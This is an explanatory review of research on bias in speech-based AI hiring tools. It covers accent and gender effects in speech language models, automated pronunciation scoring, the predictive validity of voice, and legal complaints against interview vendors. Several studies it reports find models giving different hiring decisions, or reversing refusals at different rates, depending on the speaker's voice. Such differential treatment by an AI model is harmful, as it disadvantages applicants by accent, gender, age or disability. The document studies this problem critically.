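A speech language model has no list of voice features to delete, so researchers test it by keeping the words the same and changing the voice. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used short statements from imaginary job applicants. In each statement, the applicant named a position, described relevant experience and one or two weaknesses, and asked whether they were suitable. Speech synthesisers read the statements in voices that differed in age, gender or accent (American, British, Indian, Australian and African), and four models answered yes or no.

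The table gives the unfairness score for the interview task. If a model gives one answer to each recording, the score is roughly the share of statements on which the decision changed with the voice. For accent, it compares the most different of the five accents with the other four.

| Model | Accent | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.2% | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 15.8% | 18.6% | 19.1% |
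| Gemini 2.5 | 7.5% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.0% | 16.9% | 18.2% |

Even 6% is a lot of decisions to change when the applicants said exactly the same thing. But the score counts changes in both directions, so it can't show whether any accent got fewer offers overall. Two voices with the same accent might also have received different decisions, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the variation comes from accent. The figures are smaller for accent than for gender and age, but this difference is hard to interpret because the researchers used a different speech synthesiser for the accents.

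Wu and colleagues also challenged refusals by two of the models over four more turns. Qwen2.5-Omni reversed 88% of its refusals for older men's voices and 69% for young women's, while GLM-4-Voice reversed 95% and 84%, respectively. The refusals covered awards and work assignments as well as interviews. These results suggest that a test of single answers can miss a difference that appears later in a conversation.

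*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on recordings of 406 real people reading the same paragraph aloud. Each speaker had one of six first languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Mandarin. The researchers asked the models to act as a senior HR manager and assess each candidate's competence, manner, cultural fit and pay level. They measured how much the mix of assessments varied between the groups, on a scale from 0 (the same mix for every group) to 100 (no overlap).

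The average for accent was 2.3 in the hiring task, compared with 12.3 when the same models suggested hobbies for the speakers. Only one model's hiring result was statistically significant. In a second set of recordings, with 24 speakers who each read 400 sentences, the average was 2.0, but seven of the 12 models had significant differences.

These low figures are only mildly reassuring. As Lin, Hirota and colleagues point out, most models gave nearly everyone middling competence ratings and average pay, which produces a low figure whether or not the model is fair. The speakers were reading a set text, so the models had no real interview answer to judge. If a vendor asked for a score out of 100, the model would have to make finer distinctions, and accent might then matter more. Every speaker in both sets had a first language other than English, so the test could not detect a penalty that applied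 equally to all foreign accents.

A model can act on the sound of a voice when instructed to. *The Model Hears You* (2025) describes a test in which 43 synthetic voices said, "I am looking for a software engineer position." GPT-4o had to propose a salary under a guideline that discriminated by gender, and its proposals showed strong gender bias. This isn't evidence that GPT-4o would discriminate without such a guideline. When the researchers asked it whether a student giving a presentation sounded confident, the apparent gender bias was very faint.

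Some bias in these models does not depend on sound. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight speech language models for stereotypes about women and older people, though not in hiring. The models still gave stereotyped answers when they received a transcript instead of audio, so much of the problem probably came from the underlying language model. An interview vendor that found a similar pattern could not fix it by switching to transcripts.

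Text models can also react to written markers of an accent. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how language models evaluate written interview answers. About half of the models showed no significant bias based on accent markers, but all showed bias based on hedging language.

### Advice for speakers with different accents

Some of the most detailed evidence on accent comes from an experiment that tested advice, not hiring. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to ask 40 questions in six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, American and southern British. Each accent had one male and one female voice. Three speech language models produced 2,880 answers. A separate AI model, which was not given the speakers' accents, then compared pairs of answers to the same question.

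Answers to the Eastern European voices had the lowest win rate for helpfulness, at 31.6%. They lost about 43% of their comparisons and tied the rest, so measuring the win rate against 50% would exaggerate the gap. The less helpful answers tended to be short and generic. The models were about equally polite to everyone, since 88% of the respectfulness comparisons ended in a tie.

Other ways of judging the answers gave mixed results. When the AI judge rated each answer separately on a five-point scale, accent made no significant difference. Eighteen human judges, who picked the most and least helpful of four answers at a time, found significant differences. They ranked answers to Indian voices highest and answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices below those to American voices, so the models were not consistently less helpful to people with accents from outside Britain and the United States.

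With only two voices per accent, an oddity in one cloned voice could be mistaken for an effect of accent. The Eastern European woman's voice received the least helpful answers, averaging 3.15 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the southern British woman's. Transcription may also explain part of the pattern. Two of the models transcribed all six accents about equally well, but the third, LFM2-Audio, often failed at transcription and had a wide gap in helpfulness between accents.

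The researchers also asked the models to name the speaker's accent. The models were right 19% of the time, barely better than guessing among six accents, and nearly always answered "American". A model's inability to name accents is therefore poor evidence that accents don't affect its answers.

Half of the recordings included hesitations, but Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues do not report separate results for those recordings. Even if they did, scripted hesitations would be a poor substitute for stuttering.

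### How software grades spoken English

An English test scores sound on purpose, and some interview products now include one. To grade pronunciation, software typically lines up the recording with a text, so that it can match each stretch of audio to the sound it should contain. An acoustic model, trained on many speakers, then estimates how well the audio fits the expected sound and its rivals. One common type of measure compares the expected sound with the one that fits best:

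pronunciation score = ln(P(expected sound) / P(best-fitting sound))

P is the probability the model gives to a sound, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an applicant says "I led a team of nine people", but the "d" in "led" sounds close to a "t". If the model gives "d" a probability of 0.2 and "t" a probability of 0.6, the score for that sound is ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.1. A "d" that fits better than any other sound scores 0, the maximum. The software then averages the scores across the answer.

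The score depends on whose speech the developer used to train the acoustic model. If most of the speakers were American, the score partly measures how closely an applicant's pronunciation resembles an American's. A Scottish or Nigerian applicant could lose points even if every customer would understand them.

Interview answers have no script, so the software has to align the recording with its own transcript. If an applicant pronounces "led" as "let" and the software transcribes it as "let", it scores the final "t" as correct. The applicant's pronunciation score is then too high, while any score for the content of the answer may be too low.

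Fluency grades usually combine speech rate, the number and length of pauses, and the average stretch of speech between pauses. A model trained on human examiners' grades weights these measurements, often together with vocabulary and grammar, and converts the total into a level. This can work for language learners, who often pause to search for a word, but it makes much less sense for people who stutter. In Yawatkar and colleagues' study, adults who stutter read the same English text more slowly than other adults, so a fluency grade based on speed would rate their English lower.

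### Bias in automated English scores

Groups of learners can differ in how well they speak English, so researchers look for bias by comparing people of similar overall ability. If speakers of one first language still score lower on a particular question, psychologists call this differential item functioning.

Kwako (2023), in *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, looked for bias in a speaking test for English learners in American schools. Automated transcription was less accurate for some groups than for others, but this did not bias the speaking scores. That agrees with Hickman and colleagues' result for job interviews. However, human raters' scores were biased by first language, and a BERT model trained to reproduce those scores was slightly more biased. BERT scored only the transcripts, so the study can't show how much bias scoring pronunciation or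 fluency would add.

In their survey of speech software, Lin and colleagues cite Kwako's work and a 2019 study as evidence that first language affects automated speaking scores. They warn that such bias could keep some groups below the minimum scores for university admission or scholarships. The same could happen to job applicants when an employer sets a minimum English level, and even a small bias would matter for those close to the cut-off.

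There is even less evidence on speech conditions. In Loukina and Buzick's small TOEFL study, software tended to score test takers with speech impairments higher than human raters did, but a product that relied more heavily on pauses could well score them lower.

### English grades for answers in German

In 2021, journalists showed that an interview tool could give what looked like a passing grade in English to someone speaking German. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, the reporter Hilke Schellmann applied for an invented office job through two products. One of them, Curious Thing, interviewed applicants by phone. Schellmann scored 8.5 out of 9 for English after a normal interview. Schellmann then answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics and scored 6 out of 9, as did a second attempt in German.

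The other product, MyInterview, did not grade English, but it rated the German reading a 73% match for the job. It had transcribed the German as meaningless English words, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up." A psychologist working with the company said the software had inferred personality traits from Schellmann's voice instead of the content. Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation was not a reliable basis for judging personality.

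Curious Thing did not explain its score, and its cofounder said that nobody had tested the system in German before. The software may have transcribed the German sounds as English words, as MyInterview's did, and then rated the pronunciation as a reasonable match for those words. Smooth reading would also have earned points for fluency. The test shows that a plausible English grade doesn't prove that the software recognised any English, but it involved only one speaker and two products as they were in 2021, so it can't show how common the problem was or whether current tools share it. An employer can check for this failure by submitting a recording in another language.

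## Do speech features predict job performance?

Speech features predict interviewers' ratings more reliably than they predict job performance. Two studies, from 1999 and 2007, found that employees with certain vocal qualities got somewhat better performance scores, while a study of 197 managers found no link between vocal delivery and effectiveness. Scores based only on a candidate's words have modest validity, and adding vocal features seems to improve it little.

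A lively voice may lead an interviewer to rate an applicant highly, and it may make the applicant seem outgoing. People with lively voices may also do better work. These three claims are easy to confuse, but the first two can be true even if the third is false.

### Voice and interviewers' ratings

*Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015) describes a regression model in which faster speech, fewer breaks, a wider range of words, more positive words and smiling were associated with higher interview ratings. But *Sounds like a leader* (Truninger, Ruderman and colleagues, 2020) cites 1991 research in which speakers who paused more often seemed more competent. Listeners may hear a pause as emphasis in a prepared speech but as uncertainty in an interview.

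Sounding nervous also lowers candidates' ratings. In ten-minute mock interviews with 125 students, Amanda Feiler and Deborah Powell found that interviewers gave lower ratings to students who came across as nervous, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Sound of Employability*. In *Anxiety Cues* (Miller, Gayfer and colleagues, 2018), online participants heard or read an interview with a more anxious or less anxious candidate, and they gave the more anxious candidate lower performance ratings. Listeners could easily mistake a stutter, or hesitation while searching for a word in a second language, for nerves.

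The overall effect of voice on interviewers' judgements is small. *Why visual and vocal interview cues can affect interviewers' judgments* (DeGroot and Motowidlo, 1999) combined pitch, variation in pitch, speech rate, pauses and variation in loudness into one measure. In taped interviews with 110 managers at a news publisher, this measure correlated at .20 with the interviewers' judgements, which means that voice accounts for about 4% of the variation in them. A similar measure of looks, smiling, gaze, gestures and posture correlated at .21.

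Part of that 4% may be prejudice, such as the bias against applicants who stutter in studies that Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite, or the first-language bias that Kwako found among human raters. Such bias would make voice a better predictor of ratings, but not of job performance, because a model could use voice to predict which applicants the raters mark down.

It's also unclear how much the effect differs between jobs. Martín-Raugh, who led a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 70 years of research on nonverbal cues in interviews, writes that researchers should study more specific cues and compare different types of jobs.

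### Voice and personality

Louis Hickman, who led the study of transcription errors discussed earlier, also led a 2022 study that scored personality from automated video interviews. The models used word count, pitch, head position and facial movements, among other features. According to a summary by Liff and colleagues, the models predicted interviewers' ratings of a person's personality twice as accurately as they predicted the person's own ratings. Even so, their average correlation with interviewers' ratings was only .37.

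The models therefore learned more about the impression a person makes than about how that person sees themselves. Self-ratings can be wrong too, so this doesn't prove that the interviewers were mistaken. But an impression formed in a few minutes is an indirect measure of how conscientious someone is on the job.

The scores also varied between interviews, with a correlation of .50 when people took a second one about 16 days later. At that level, someone who scored in the top half the first time has about a two-in-three chance of doing so again. The personality scores did, however, predict college grades. WTOP's *Can algorithms assess job candidates better than humans?* (2024) says the research shows that automated interviews can be effective and objective, which is more confident than these figures justify.

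Truninger and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people inferred personality from a single spoken word. In *Can nonverbal cues be used to make meaningful personality attributions*, raters judged managers' personalities from one channel at a time, such as the voice alone. How extraverted a manager sounded explained the link between voice and interview ratings. This research also used taped interviews with 110 managers, possibly the same ones as in DeGroot and Motowidlo's study, so it may not be independent evidence.

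These findings suggest how a medical condition could lower an applicant's rating. If an interviewer or a model takes flat pitch as a sign of introversion, an outgoing applicant with Parkinson's could get a lower rating for seeming introverted.

### Voice and performance at work

DeGroot and Motowidlo provide some of the best evidence that voice relates to performance. The combined voice measure correlated at .20 with performance ratings among the 110 managers at the news publisher, and at .18 with supervisors' ratings among 60 managers at utility companies.

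Both samples are small. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result. By the usual calculation, it runs from about .01 to .37 for the publisher and from about −.08 to .41 for the utilities. The paper reports both correlations as statistically significant, but the interval for the utilities includes zero. Because the two results agree closely, together they make a small positive relation more plausible than either does alone.

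Liking, trust and perceived credibility explained the relation between voice and performance ratings. People may trust a manager who has an appealing voice, and that trust may help the manager get things done, in which case voice does contribute to performance. Or supervisors may like the voice and rate the same work more generously. The correlation would look the same either way, but in the second case an employer who selected on voice would get managers who were better liked but did no better work.

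DeGroot and Kluemper (2007), in *Evidence of predictive and incremental validity of personality factors, vocal attractiveness*, studied 154 customer service employees. Those with more attractive voices got better interview ratings and performed better at work. Agreeableness and conscientiousness also predicted performance more strongly among these employees, perhaps because customers notice a helpful attitude more when they enjoy listening to the person. This is useful evidence that voice can predict performance in a job that is mostly talking. But attractiveness is a listener's judgement, and listeners may find a familiar accent more attractive than an unfamiliar one.

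Truninger and colleagues designed their study to distinguish between seeming like a leader and being an effective one. On the first day of a leadership course, 197 managers who had not met before gave short campaign speeches and voted for the leaders of a simulated company. Software from VoiceVibes predicted how captivating an average listener would find each voice. Peers and direct reports from the managers' real workplaces rated the managers' skills, and their bosses rated their effectiveness.

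Managers with a more captivating delivery won more votes in the election, but their bosses did not rate them as more effective. Managers with better-rated skills were more effective at work but did not win more votes. A one-way interview resembles the election because in both, strangers judge someone from a short recording.

This result doesn't rule out a small effect on performance, because a study of 197 people would miss a true correlation of .10 about seven times in ten. VoiceVibes supported the research and employed one of the authors, but the company had little obvious reason to want a finding that its scores were unrelated to effectiveness. Truninger and colleagues cite a 2011 laboratory study with a similar pattern, in which people with attractive voices seemed to behave like more effective leaders but did not necessarily get better results.

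In SHRM's 2021 article on Hirevue, AI ethics lecturer Merve Hickok said it was a flawed assumption that intonation or word choice has a credible causal link with success at work. The evidence on intonation mostly supports Hickok, since a correlation of about .20 with supervisors' opinions doesn't establish a cause. The objection is less convincing for word choice, because words can describe relevant experience.

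### What scores based on words predict

Liff and colleagues' scores, which use only words, had an average correlation of .24 with job performance among 1,124 people in five organisations. This is a useful baseline for judging what voice could add.

| Job | People | Measure of performance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance sales by phone | 228 | Revenue compared with marketing costs | .27 |
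| Call centre of a sports shop chain | 165 | Quality reviews, including customer surveys | .23 |
| Customer service for an insurer | 259 | Customer satisfaction | .26 |
| Maintenance at a manufacturer | 292 | Supervisor's rating | .20 |
| Customer service for another insurance call centre | 180 | Supervisor's rating | .23 |

The results are consistent, and the first measures performance in money rather than by opinion. But four of the five samples come from call centres, so we can learn little from the average about other workers, such as accountants or nurses. The study, written mostly by Hirevue employees, cites an average correlation of .32 between human ratings of structured interviews and performance, across 105 results from other research. No human raters scored the interviews in these five samples, so the study can't show whether people would have done better with the same applicants.

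Liff and colleagues deliberately left out pitch, cadence and tone, partly because Booth and colleagues had found that nonverbal features can widen gaps between groups. Liff and colleagues argue that researchers need substantial evidence that such features improve accuracy without widening gaps before employers use them to select people. Their text-only scores showed small gaps by gender, age and race. In the organisations where they could check, the largest gap was 0.20 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.14 in the training data. They did not compare scores by accent or disability.

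A score based on words can still depend on how an applicant speaks. The software's communication score had an average correlation of .74 with its scores for other competencies, but .66 with the human ratings of communication that it was supposed to reproduce. Clear, full answers may therefore raise every score. If so, an applicant who gives short answers because speaking takes effort could lose points for problem solving and teamwork as well as communication.

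Liu, McNeney and colleagues at Amazon found a weaker link with performance in *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*. They asked recently hired professionals at a large technology company to record spoken responses to five workplace scenarios, and a BERT model scored the transcripts for skills such as decision making. The overall score correlated at .12 with managers' ratings of job performance. Like Liff and colleagues, they chose text over audio because a model trained on audio might learn to associate accent and pitch with high or low scores.

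Both sets of correlations probably understate the true relation, partly because managers' ratings are inconsistent. If two managers often disagree about the same employee, even a perfect test can't match their ratings closely. Researchers adjust for this with the formula

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the performance ratings)

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well different managers agree. Liu and colleagues use a value of .52 from earlier research, which raises their correlation from .12 to .12 / √.52, or .17. The company had already rejected many weaker applicants, leaving less variation among employees for the test to detect. Correcting for this as well raises the figure to .23. The same corrections would raise DeGroot and Motowidlo's correlations for voice, so a fair comparison should correct both sets of figures or neither. The calculations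 below use uncorrected figures.

### How much does voice add to words?

An employer that already scores the words in an interview needs to know the incremental validity of voice, which is how much voice improves the prediction of job performance from words alone. This figure is more useful than the correlation between voice and performance because, if fluent speakers also tend to give better answers, much of the information in their voices is already in the transcript.

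The best weighted combination of two scores has this correlation with performance:

R = √[(a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)]

Here a is the correlation between the text score and performance, b is the correlation between the voice score and performance, and c is the correlation between the two scores. Suppose a is .24, as in Liff and colleagues' study, b is .10 and c is .40. Then

R = √[(.0576 + .0100 − .0192) / .84] = .24

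Adding voice to the text score has not changed the correlation with job performance at two decimal places. The overlap between voice and the text score would by itself give voice a correlation of .096 (.24 × .40) with performance, which accounts for nearly all of the observed .10.

The result depends on three correlations. The next table keeps the text score's correlation at .24 and varies the other two. The last column shows how often the combined score would pick the better performer from two random applicants, assuming bell-shaped scores.

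| Voice and performance | Voice and text | Combined correlation | Better performer picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .40 | .24 | 57.7% |
| .10 | 0 | .26 | 58.4% |
| .20 | .40 | .27 | 58.6% |
| .20 | 0 | .31 | 60.1% |

The third row uses DeGroot and Motowidlo's higher figure for voice. Even then, the employer would pick the better performer only about one more time in a hundred. The fourth row is more favourable to voice, but it holds only if people who speak well give no better answers than anyone else, which seems unlikely.

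A voice score can slightly improve overall accuracy while greatly reducing a few applicants' chances, and a developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss the harm. Suppose the voice score in the third row measured only pausing, and applicants who stutter paused for about three standard deviations longer than others, as in Yawatkar and colleagues' study. If the weights were chosen to best predict performance across all applicants, that difference would lower an applicant's combined score by 1.4 standard deviations. If 30% of fluent applicants passed, only about 3% of applicants who stutter would pass with equally good answers, assuming scores in both groups have the same spread.

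Hirevue's experience is consistent with a small gain. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, wrote that nonverbal data no longer added significant predictive power to an analysis of language. The post refers to the company's published research on audio and visual features, but gives no correlations or sample sizes. Zuloaga estimated that nonverbal data contributed 0.25% of predictive power in most cases and 4% in customer-facing jobs. These estimates include facial data, so the voice alone presumably contributed less. Kevin Parker, then Hirevue's chief executive, told Kahn that the extra value was not worth the concern it caused.

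Hirevue was under criticism and had a reason to play down the value of what it was removing, but it would have had less reason to give up a feature that made its predictions much more accurate. An independent study comparing text-only and text-plus-voice scores against job performance would be better evidence than the company's figures or the invented ones above.

### What a model learns from human ratings

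Hirevue's and Amazon's models receive only text, but the people who rated the training examples watched or heard the applicants. Liff and colleagues told raters to focus on the content of the answers, and Liu and colleagues trained theirs to minimise bias from demographic cues in the audio. Such training may help, but raters can't avoid hearing an applicant's accent.

A more direct approach is to give different raters the same interviews in different forms. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, did this with 100 video interviews from an assessment company. They randomly assigned raters in the United States and India to read the text, hear the audio or watch the video, and measured the raters' attitudes, such as nationalism and trust in their own feelings. They found that raters can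 differ systematically, and that a developer who measures these differences during training can correct for some of them. A vendor could use the same design to check for accent bias. If raters who heard applicants with a certain accent scored them lower than raters who read accurate transcripts, the vendor could train its model on the transcript ratings.

Training a model on thousands of ratings makes it less likely to reproduce the effect of one rater's bad mood. In Amazon's study, individual raters agreed only weakly with one another (.21 to .29, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model's scores correlated at .66 to .74 with the average of at least five raters, which one rater's mood also affects little. But if most raters mark down the same accent, averaging keeps the bias, so a model can be more accurate than any individual rater and still treat one group unfairly.

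### An experiment comparing software with recruiters

Avery and colleagues, the economists who tested audio and video interviews on applicants for technology jobs, also compared a commercial scoring tool with four professional recruiters. The software scored only transcripts, while the recruiters heard or watched the same 1,019 interviews and scored them by the same criteria. About a year after the applications, the researchers found roughly 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn.

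The software's scores predicted whether applicants later had a new job or role better than the recruiters' scores did. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher with the software were about 7 percentage points more likely to have one (this figure is from the paper's table; the text gives 9.5). The difference was about 4 points for the recruiters' scores. When the researchers put both scores in one model, the software's score still predicted a new job and the recruiters' score added almost nothing.

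Neither the software's scores nor the recruiters' strongly predicted who got a new job. The software's scores explained 2% of the variation (a correlation of about .14), and the recruiters' explained 0.6% (about .08). The evidence for a difference between them was also fairly weak. It was stronger for seniority, but that measure used each applicant's latest job title rather than any promotion, so the software may have identified people who were already senior.

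Getting a new job doesn't necessarily mean someone performs well, since some people change jobs because they did badly in the last one. Most employers also interview applicants, so a score that predicts a new job may partly predict who will do well in the next interview. The experiment is still valuable because the researchers followed people beyond the first employer's decision, which most studies of interview software don't do.

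The recruiters heard the applicants' voices but did not predict better than software that had only the words. This is evidence against the idea that voices carry much useful information that transcripts lose, but it isn't proof, because the recruiters had other weaknesses. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first, with correlations above .80, compared with .49 to .56 for the software. Their scores also drifted and became less predictive over the working day. To isolate the effect of voice, researchers would need to give some recruiters transcripts and others recordings, then compare both sets of scores with job performance.

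Compared with the software, the recruiters scored men higher and Black and Hispanic applicants lower. Software that ignores the voice can therefore produce a more diverse shortlist than people who hear it. However, Avery and colleagues did not test whether voice caused the difference, and did not compare applicants by accent or disability.

### When being understood is part of the job

The case for scoring speech is strongest when speaking is a large part of the work. An emergency call handler has to give instructions that a frightened caller can follow the first time. A customer who can't understand an agent's explanation of a bill will have to call again. An employer hiring for such jobs has good reason to check whether applicants can make themselves understood, and a transcript can't fully show this. DeGroot and Kluemper's results and Hirevue's higher figure for customer-facing jobs both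 fit the idea that voice matters more in these jobs.

But being understood is different from having a familiar accent or speaking fluently.

| Quality | What it means | How an employer could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | How much of the message listeners understand | Ask listeners to write down what they heard and count the correct words or facts |
| Accent | How far pronunciation differs from what a listener is used to | Ask listeners how strong the accent sounds |
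| Fluency | How smoothly and quickly someone speaks | Measure speech rate, pauses and repetitions |

Suppose three agents each read 50 order numbers to customers over the phone. The first has a strong accent, and customers write down 49 correctly. The second stutters and takes a third longer, and customers also get 49 right. The third speaks quickly in a local accent but mumbles, and customers get 41. Only the third agent has an intelligibility problem, but a fluency score would probably rank that agent first, and a pronunciation score based on local speakers might too.

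Speed matters in some jobs. For an emergency call handler, a few seconds' delay could be serious, so an employer might reasonably test how quickly applicants can give a clear instruction. In most customer service work, a slightly longer call is a drawback the employer can weigh against the agent's other strengths. In either case, testing the task itself would be more informative than counting pauses while an applicant describes a past achievement. People may also pause more when recalling a story for a recording than when explaining a familiar procedure.

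Employers who test intelligibility should choose listeners who resemble the people the employee will talk to, because someone who has never heard a Nigerian accent may miss words that a regular customer would catch. They should let the listeners ask for a repetition if those people could do so on the job. Employers could set the pass mark by testing current employees who do the work well.

Software cannot yet safely replace those listeners, because transcription accuracy, pronunciation scores and acoustic measures of clarity can all differ from how well people understand the speaker.

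Employers that judge performance by customer satisfaction scores risk training a model to reproduce customers' prejudice, because a customer who dislikes an agent's accent may give a low score even after a call that solved the problem. In one of Liff and colleagues' samples, customers answered separate questions about the service, the resolution of their problem and whether they would recommend the company. These customers had contacted agents by phone or chat, so an employer with similar data could compare the same agent's ratings by phone and by chat. If an agent solved problems equally often in both but got lower satisfaction scores by phone, the employer should check whether customers had trouble understanding the agent or were reacting to the accent.

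## What have the complaints against interview vendors alleged, and what came of them?

Since 2019, applicants and advocacy groups have brought at least five sets of complaints over interview software from Hirevue, Aon and Criteria. None has led to a public finding that the software misjudged anyone's speech. The only one known to have reached a judge, a lawsuit over CVS's use of Hirevue, ended in a settlement before the court decided what the software did.

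A complaint gives one side's allegations, usually before the other side has had to hand over any documents. It can be good evidence of what an applicant experienced, such as a refused request for captions, and of what a company wrote about its own product. It is weaker evidence of why an applicant got a low score, because applicants and their lawyers rarely see the score, the transcript or the settings the employer chose. Lawyers often introduce allegations about such things with "upon information and belief", meaning that their client believes them without knowing them first-hand.

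### EPIC's complaint about Hirevue

On November 6, 2019, EPIC accused Hirevue of unfair and deceptive business practices in a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices such practices.

The deception claim was about Hirevue's statement that it did not use facial recognition, although the company also said it analysed applicants' facial expressions and movements. Many people take "facial recognition" to mean identifying a person, and in that sense the statement could have been true. EPIC relied on the FTC's wider definition, which includes software that analyses the geometry of a face to predict expressions or emotions.

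The unfairness claim also covered applicants' voices. EPIC counted intonation and inflection among the tens of thousands of "biometric data points" that Hirevue collected from each interview. Applicants could not opt out, find out how the algorithms used this data, or meaningfully challenge the result, and EPIC argued that some lost work because of this. According to EPIC, even Hirevue did not know how some of its algorithms reached their results.

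EPIC based much of its case on Hirevue's own public statements, and the complaint was better evidence of what data Hirevue collected than of harm to applicants. In its summary of the complaint, EPIC warns that models trained on a firm's top performers can perpetuate past bias, but it doesn't describe an applicant whom the software misjudged or discuss accents or speech impairments.

EPIC's page on the case lists no decision by the FTC. Hirevue dropped facial analysis from new assessments within months of the filing and began dropping speech inputs in 2021. Its chief executive said the extra value of nonverbal data was not worth the concern it caused. The complaint may have contributed to that concern, but so did press coverage from the same period, so it's hard to say how much difference the complaint made.

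### The lie detector suit against CVS

Brendan Baker applied to CVS for a supply chain job in Massachusetts in January 2021 and took a Hirevue interview, but CVS did not hire him. In April 2023 he sued under a state law that bans employers from giving applicants lie detector tests and requires a notice of the ban on every job application. Nobody had tried to enforce the notice requirement in nearly 40 years, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Increase in Class Actions Alleging Violations of Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute* (2024).

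The law defines a lie detector broadly. It covers any device or written examination used to help detect deception, verify truthfulness or give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty of an individual". In the *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), Baker's lawyers argued that a Hirevue interview fits this definition. They offered four main kinds of evidence:

- A Hirevue blog post said that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection" and screen out people who embellish.
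- Applicants could face questions such as "What does integrity mean to you?"
- A Hirevue patent listed honesty and integrity among the qualities an interview might assess, and the company's website included "integrity and honor" in its definition of conscientiousness.
- Hirevue allegedly sent videos to Affectiva, a company whose software analyses facial and vocal expressions for signs of emotion.

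The blog post is the most damaging of these, because the law covers tests that merely purport to detect deception. The questions are weaker evidence, because a human interviewer who asks about integrity also forms an opinion of the applicant's honesty, and few people would call that a lie detector test. Baker's case was stronger if software scored the answers for honesty, but his lawyers cited material about Hirevue's products in general, not about the assessment CVS used, and most of Hirevue's customers did not use automated scoring at the time.

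The evidence about facial analysis was also old. One source for the Affectiva claim was a 2016 slide presentation, made five years before Baker's interview. By January 2021, Hirevue had been leaving facial analysis out of new assessments for about a year, so the software could have analysed Baker's face only if CVS was still using an older assessment. The claim that Hirevue analysed voice intonation fits the dates better, since the company did not announce the end of speech inputs until September 2021. Baker's lawyers took this claim from a Georgetown Law Journal article, which also said that Hirevue had used facial expressions "up until recently".

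CVS asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that applicants had no right to sue over a missing notice and that Baker had suffered no injury a court could recognise. In October 2023, a judge refused to end the case, according to Law360's *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation et al*. In February 2024, Judge Patti Saris also refused to dismiss the notice claim, as New England Biz Law Update (2024) reported. That left Baker free to pursue all his claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can’t Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024).

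These rulings provide little evidence about Hirevue, because a judge considering a request for dismissal assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The notice claim did not depend on the interview software. Baker wanted to represent everyone who had applied for a CVS job in Massachusetts, with those who took a Hirevue interview as a smaller group within the class.

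On July 17, 2024, Baker and CVS told the court they had settled. The notice gave no details of any payment or change in CVS's practices, according to HR Dive (2024). *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (Mealey's, 2024) describes a settlement of Baker's individual claims, so other applicants probably gained nothing directly.

In the next two months, Baker's law firm sued two more retailers over missing notices, Jones Day reports. The law sets minimum damages of $500 per person, so a class of 10,000 applicants could claim $5 million without showing that any software had misjudged them. That makes missing notices attractive to sue over, but such suits are unlikely to reveal much about how interview software works.

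### The ACLU's complaints about Aon

Aon, a consulting firm that also sells hiring tests, says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year. In late 2023, according to Law360, the ACLU filed charges against Aon and an employer at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal job discrimination law. The charges concerned a biracial, autistic applicant who had taken two Aon tests, a personality questionnaire called ADEPT-15 and a memory game called gridChallenge.

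In May 2024, the ACLU also filed a complaint with the FTC, *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), accusing Aon of falsely marketing its tests as "bias-free" and as having "no adverse impact". The complaint added a third product, vidAssess-AI, which scores one-way video interviews. The ACLU does not say that its client took such an interview.

The ACLU explained how vidAssess-AI works using a promotional video, a patent application and a doctoral dissertation by Richard Justenhoven, one of the tool's developers. IBM's Watson software transcribes the applicant's answer. A version of BERT then searches the transcript for words and phrases that count for or against each personality trait in ADEPT-15. Aon's video shows a transcript with favourable phrases circled in green and unfavourable ones in red. This description gives tone and pauses no direct role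 in the score, so any harm from an applicant's speech would come mainly through the transcript.

The ACLU cited Koenecke and colleagues' finding that IBM's speech recognition made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. It acknowledged that Aon might use a different version, and claimed only that transcripts "may be less accurate" for Black applicants. Less accurate transcripts may not change many scores, however. Hickman and colleagues found that transcription accuracy differed between groups in mock interviews, but they found no meaningful bias in the resulting scores. That study did not test Aon's software, and Aon had published no technical report on vidAssess-AI that could show whether transcription errors affect its scores.

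The ACLU had better evidence on the other two tests, because it could use Aon's own figures. On gridChallenge, Black test takers scored an average of 0.48 standard deviations lower than white test takers. If half the white test takers passed, about 32% of Black test takers would, assuming both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. That gap is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim of "no adverse impact". When people took ADEPT-15 twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their two scores was below .70 for 10 of the 15 traits. Aon had advised employers not to buy tests with a reliability below that level.

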